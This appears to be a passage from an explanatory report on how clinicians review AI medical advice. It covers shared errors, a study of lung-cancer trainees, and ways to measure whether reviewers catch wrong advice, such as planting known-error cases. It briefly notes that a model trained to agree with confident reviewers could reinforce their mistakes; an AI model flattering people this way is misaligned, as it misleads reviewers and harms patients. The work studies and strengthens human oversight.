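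A different method of checking can have a similar effect. For example, a reviewer might recalculate a drug dose from the patient's weight instead of reading through the AI's reasoning. If the reviewer in the running example still erred on 10% of cases overall, but equally often on hard and easy cases, *k*(wrong) would fall from 22% to 10% and joint failure would fall to 2.1%.

Developers can also train the AI to be accurate on cases where people tend to err. The index *t*(*x*) helps identify the kinds of case where fewer AI errors would help most. But if this training makes the AI less accurate elsewhere, the reviewer will see more wrong advice. Suppose the AI in the running example errs on 10% of hard cases and 5% of easy ones, instead of 17% and 2%. Its overall error rate rises from 5% to 6%, while *S* falls from 1.1% to 0.8%. With *d* at 36%, joint failure rises to 2.7%. This change lowers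 joint failure only if *d* is below about 23%, so a hospital may need to reduce influence first.

People may also lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel confident. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* proposes switching between two models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and one trained to be right where they are unsure. Each is less accurate than a standard model, but together they improved team accuracy by up to 9%. The teams were simulated from real data on people's accuracy and confidence, so the idea still needs a trial with real reviewers. The agreeable model could also reinforce a reviewer's confident mistakes.

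### AI help in training and during the task

AI can affect shared errors before a reviewer sees any real case. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on lung-cancer diagnosis with 576 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital. In the first, 336 trainees attended a 25-minute workshop on ten cases and then judged 30 scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to have AI help in the workshop, during the task, both or neither.

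To measure how far errors coincided, they took each scan that a trainee misread, counted how many of the other 83 trainees in the group had also misread it, and averaged the counts. This score falls when people make fewer errors, even if those errors coincide as much as before. The fourth column of the table therefore gives the score we would expect if the group's errors fell on scans at random.

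| AI help | Accuracy | Common-error score | Expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.1 | 26.7 | 1.8 |
| Training only | 71.0% | 41.3 | 24.1 | 1.7 |
| Task only | 75.5% | 25.7 | 20.3 | 1.3 |
| Both | 81.3% | 21.2 | 15.5 | 1.4 |

AI help in training made trainees more accurate but hardly changed how much their errors overlapped, while AI help during the task reduced the overlap a lot. The same pattern appears in simulated votes by panels of three, whose accuracy fell short of what independent errors would give by 5.1 percentage points with no AI, 6.4 with help in training only, and 2.3 with help during the task only. A hospital that wants a useful second opinion should therefore not assume that better training will make readers' errors overlap less.

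These figures compare trainees with each other. For overlap with the AI, the useful numbers are the error rates on the five scans it misread. Trainees with help only during the task were wrong on 33% of them, and those who had also trained with it on 35%. On the scans the AI got right, training with it lowered the error rate from 23% to 16%. So it helped trainees use right advice but not catch wrong advice, as far as five scans can show. (The paper reports better resistance to wrong advice when it counts the AI as calling cancer only above a probability of 95%. But 13 scans then count as AI errors, including cancers that the AI had rated as more likely than not.)

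AI help given only during the task also lowered the share of cancers that trainees found by 8 percentage points, even as their overall accuracy improved.

In the second experiment, some trainees had AI help for only the first 15 scans. On the next 15, they were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for trainees who never had AI help. Their common-error score was lower, at 18.4 against 31.9. Both scores were nearly twice what chance would give, so most of the difference came from making fewer errors.

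### Confirming that fewer errors get through

After changing the arrangement, a hospital may be tempted to look at how often reviewers agree with the AI, because it can count this without knowing the right answers. For a yes-or-no question,

agreement = (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*(right)) + *p* × *q*(wrong)

In the running example, agreement is 90%. If the change removes all the influence of wrong advice, *q*(wrong) falls to 22% and agreement falls to 88.6%. If the change instead leaves *q*(wrong) at 50% and removes all the benefit of right advice, *q*(right) rises to 9.4% and agreement also falls to 88.6%. The override rate is 11.4% in both cases, so it can't show whether the change helped or did harm. The users' confidence is no better a guide, since the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study relied more on the AI when they felt more confident while using it.

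The hospital needs to measure *q*(wrong) before and after the change, with the same version of the AI and a similar mix of cases. Ideally, it would randomly assign reviewers to the old and new arrangements, so that practice or a change in staff can't explain the result. It should also measure *k*(wrong), to see whether influence or shared difficulty changed, and *q*(right), to see whether the change did harm in cases where the AI is right. If the new arrangement withholds advice, the software should still record what the AI would have said. Otherwise errors in the withheld advice won't be counted, and joint failures will appear to fall even if patients receive the same wrong treatment.

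The hospital needs about 93 cases with wrong advice under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in *q*(wrong) from 50% to 30%. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the hospital has to find the right answers to nearly 1,900 cases for each arrangement.

A quicker method is for the hospital to slip old cases with known wrong advice into the normal queue and count how many the reviewers catch. It should choose cases that the AI really got wrong, since randomly planted errors tend to be easier to catch. Using old cases also avoids giving wrong advice about a patient who is waiting for treatment.

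Planted errors may keep reviewers alert, especially where real errors are too rare to notice, as with missed cancers. But too many could make reviewers distrust correct advice, and reviewers might learn to spot planted errors without getting better at catching real ones, so the hospital should still follow up some ordinary cases. If one case in 100 is a planted error, the share of advice that is wrong rises only from 5% to about 6%. At that rate, twenty reviewers who each read 40 cases a shift would get through the 93 planted cases in about 12 shifts.
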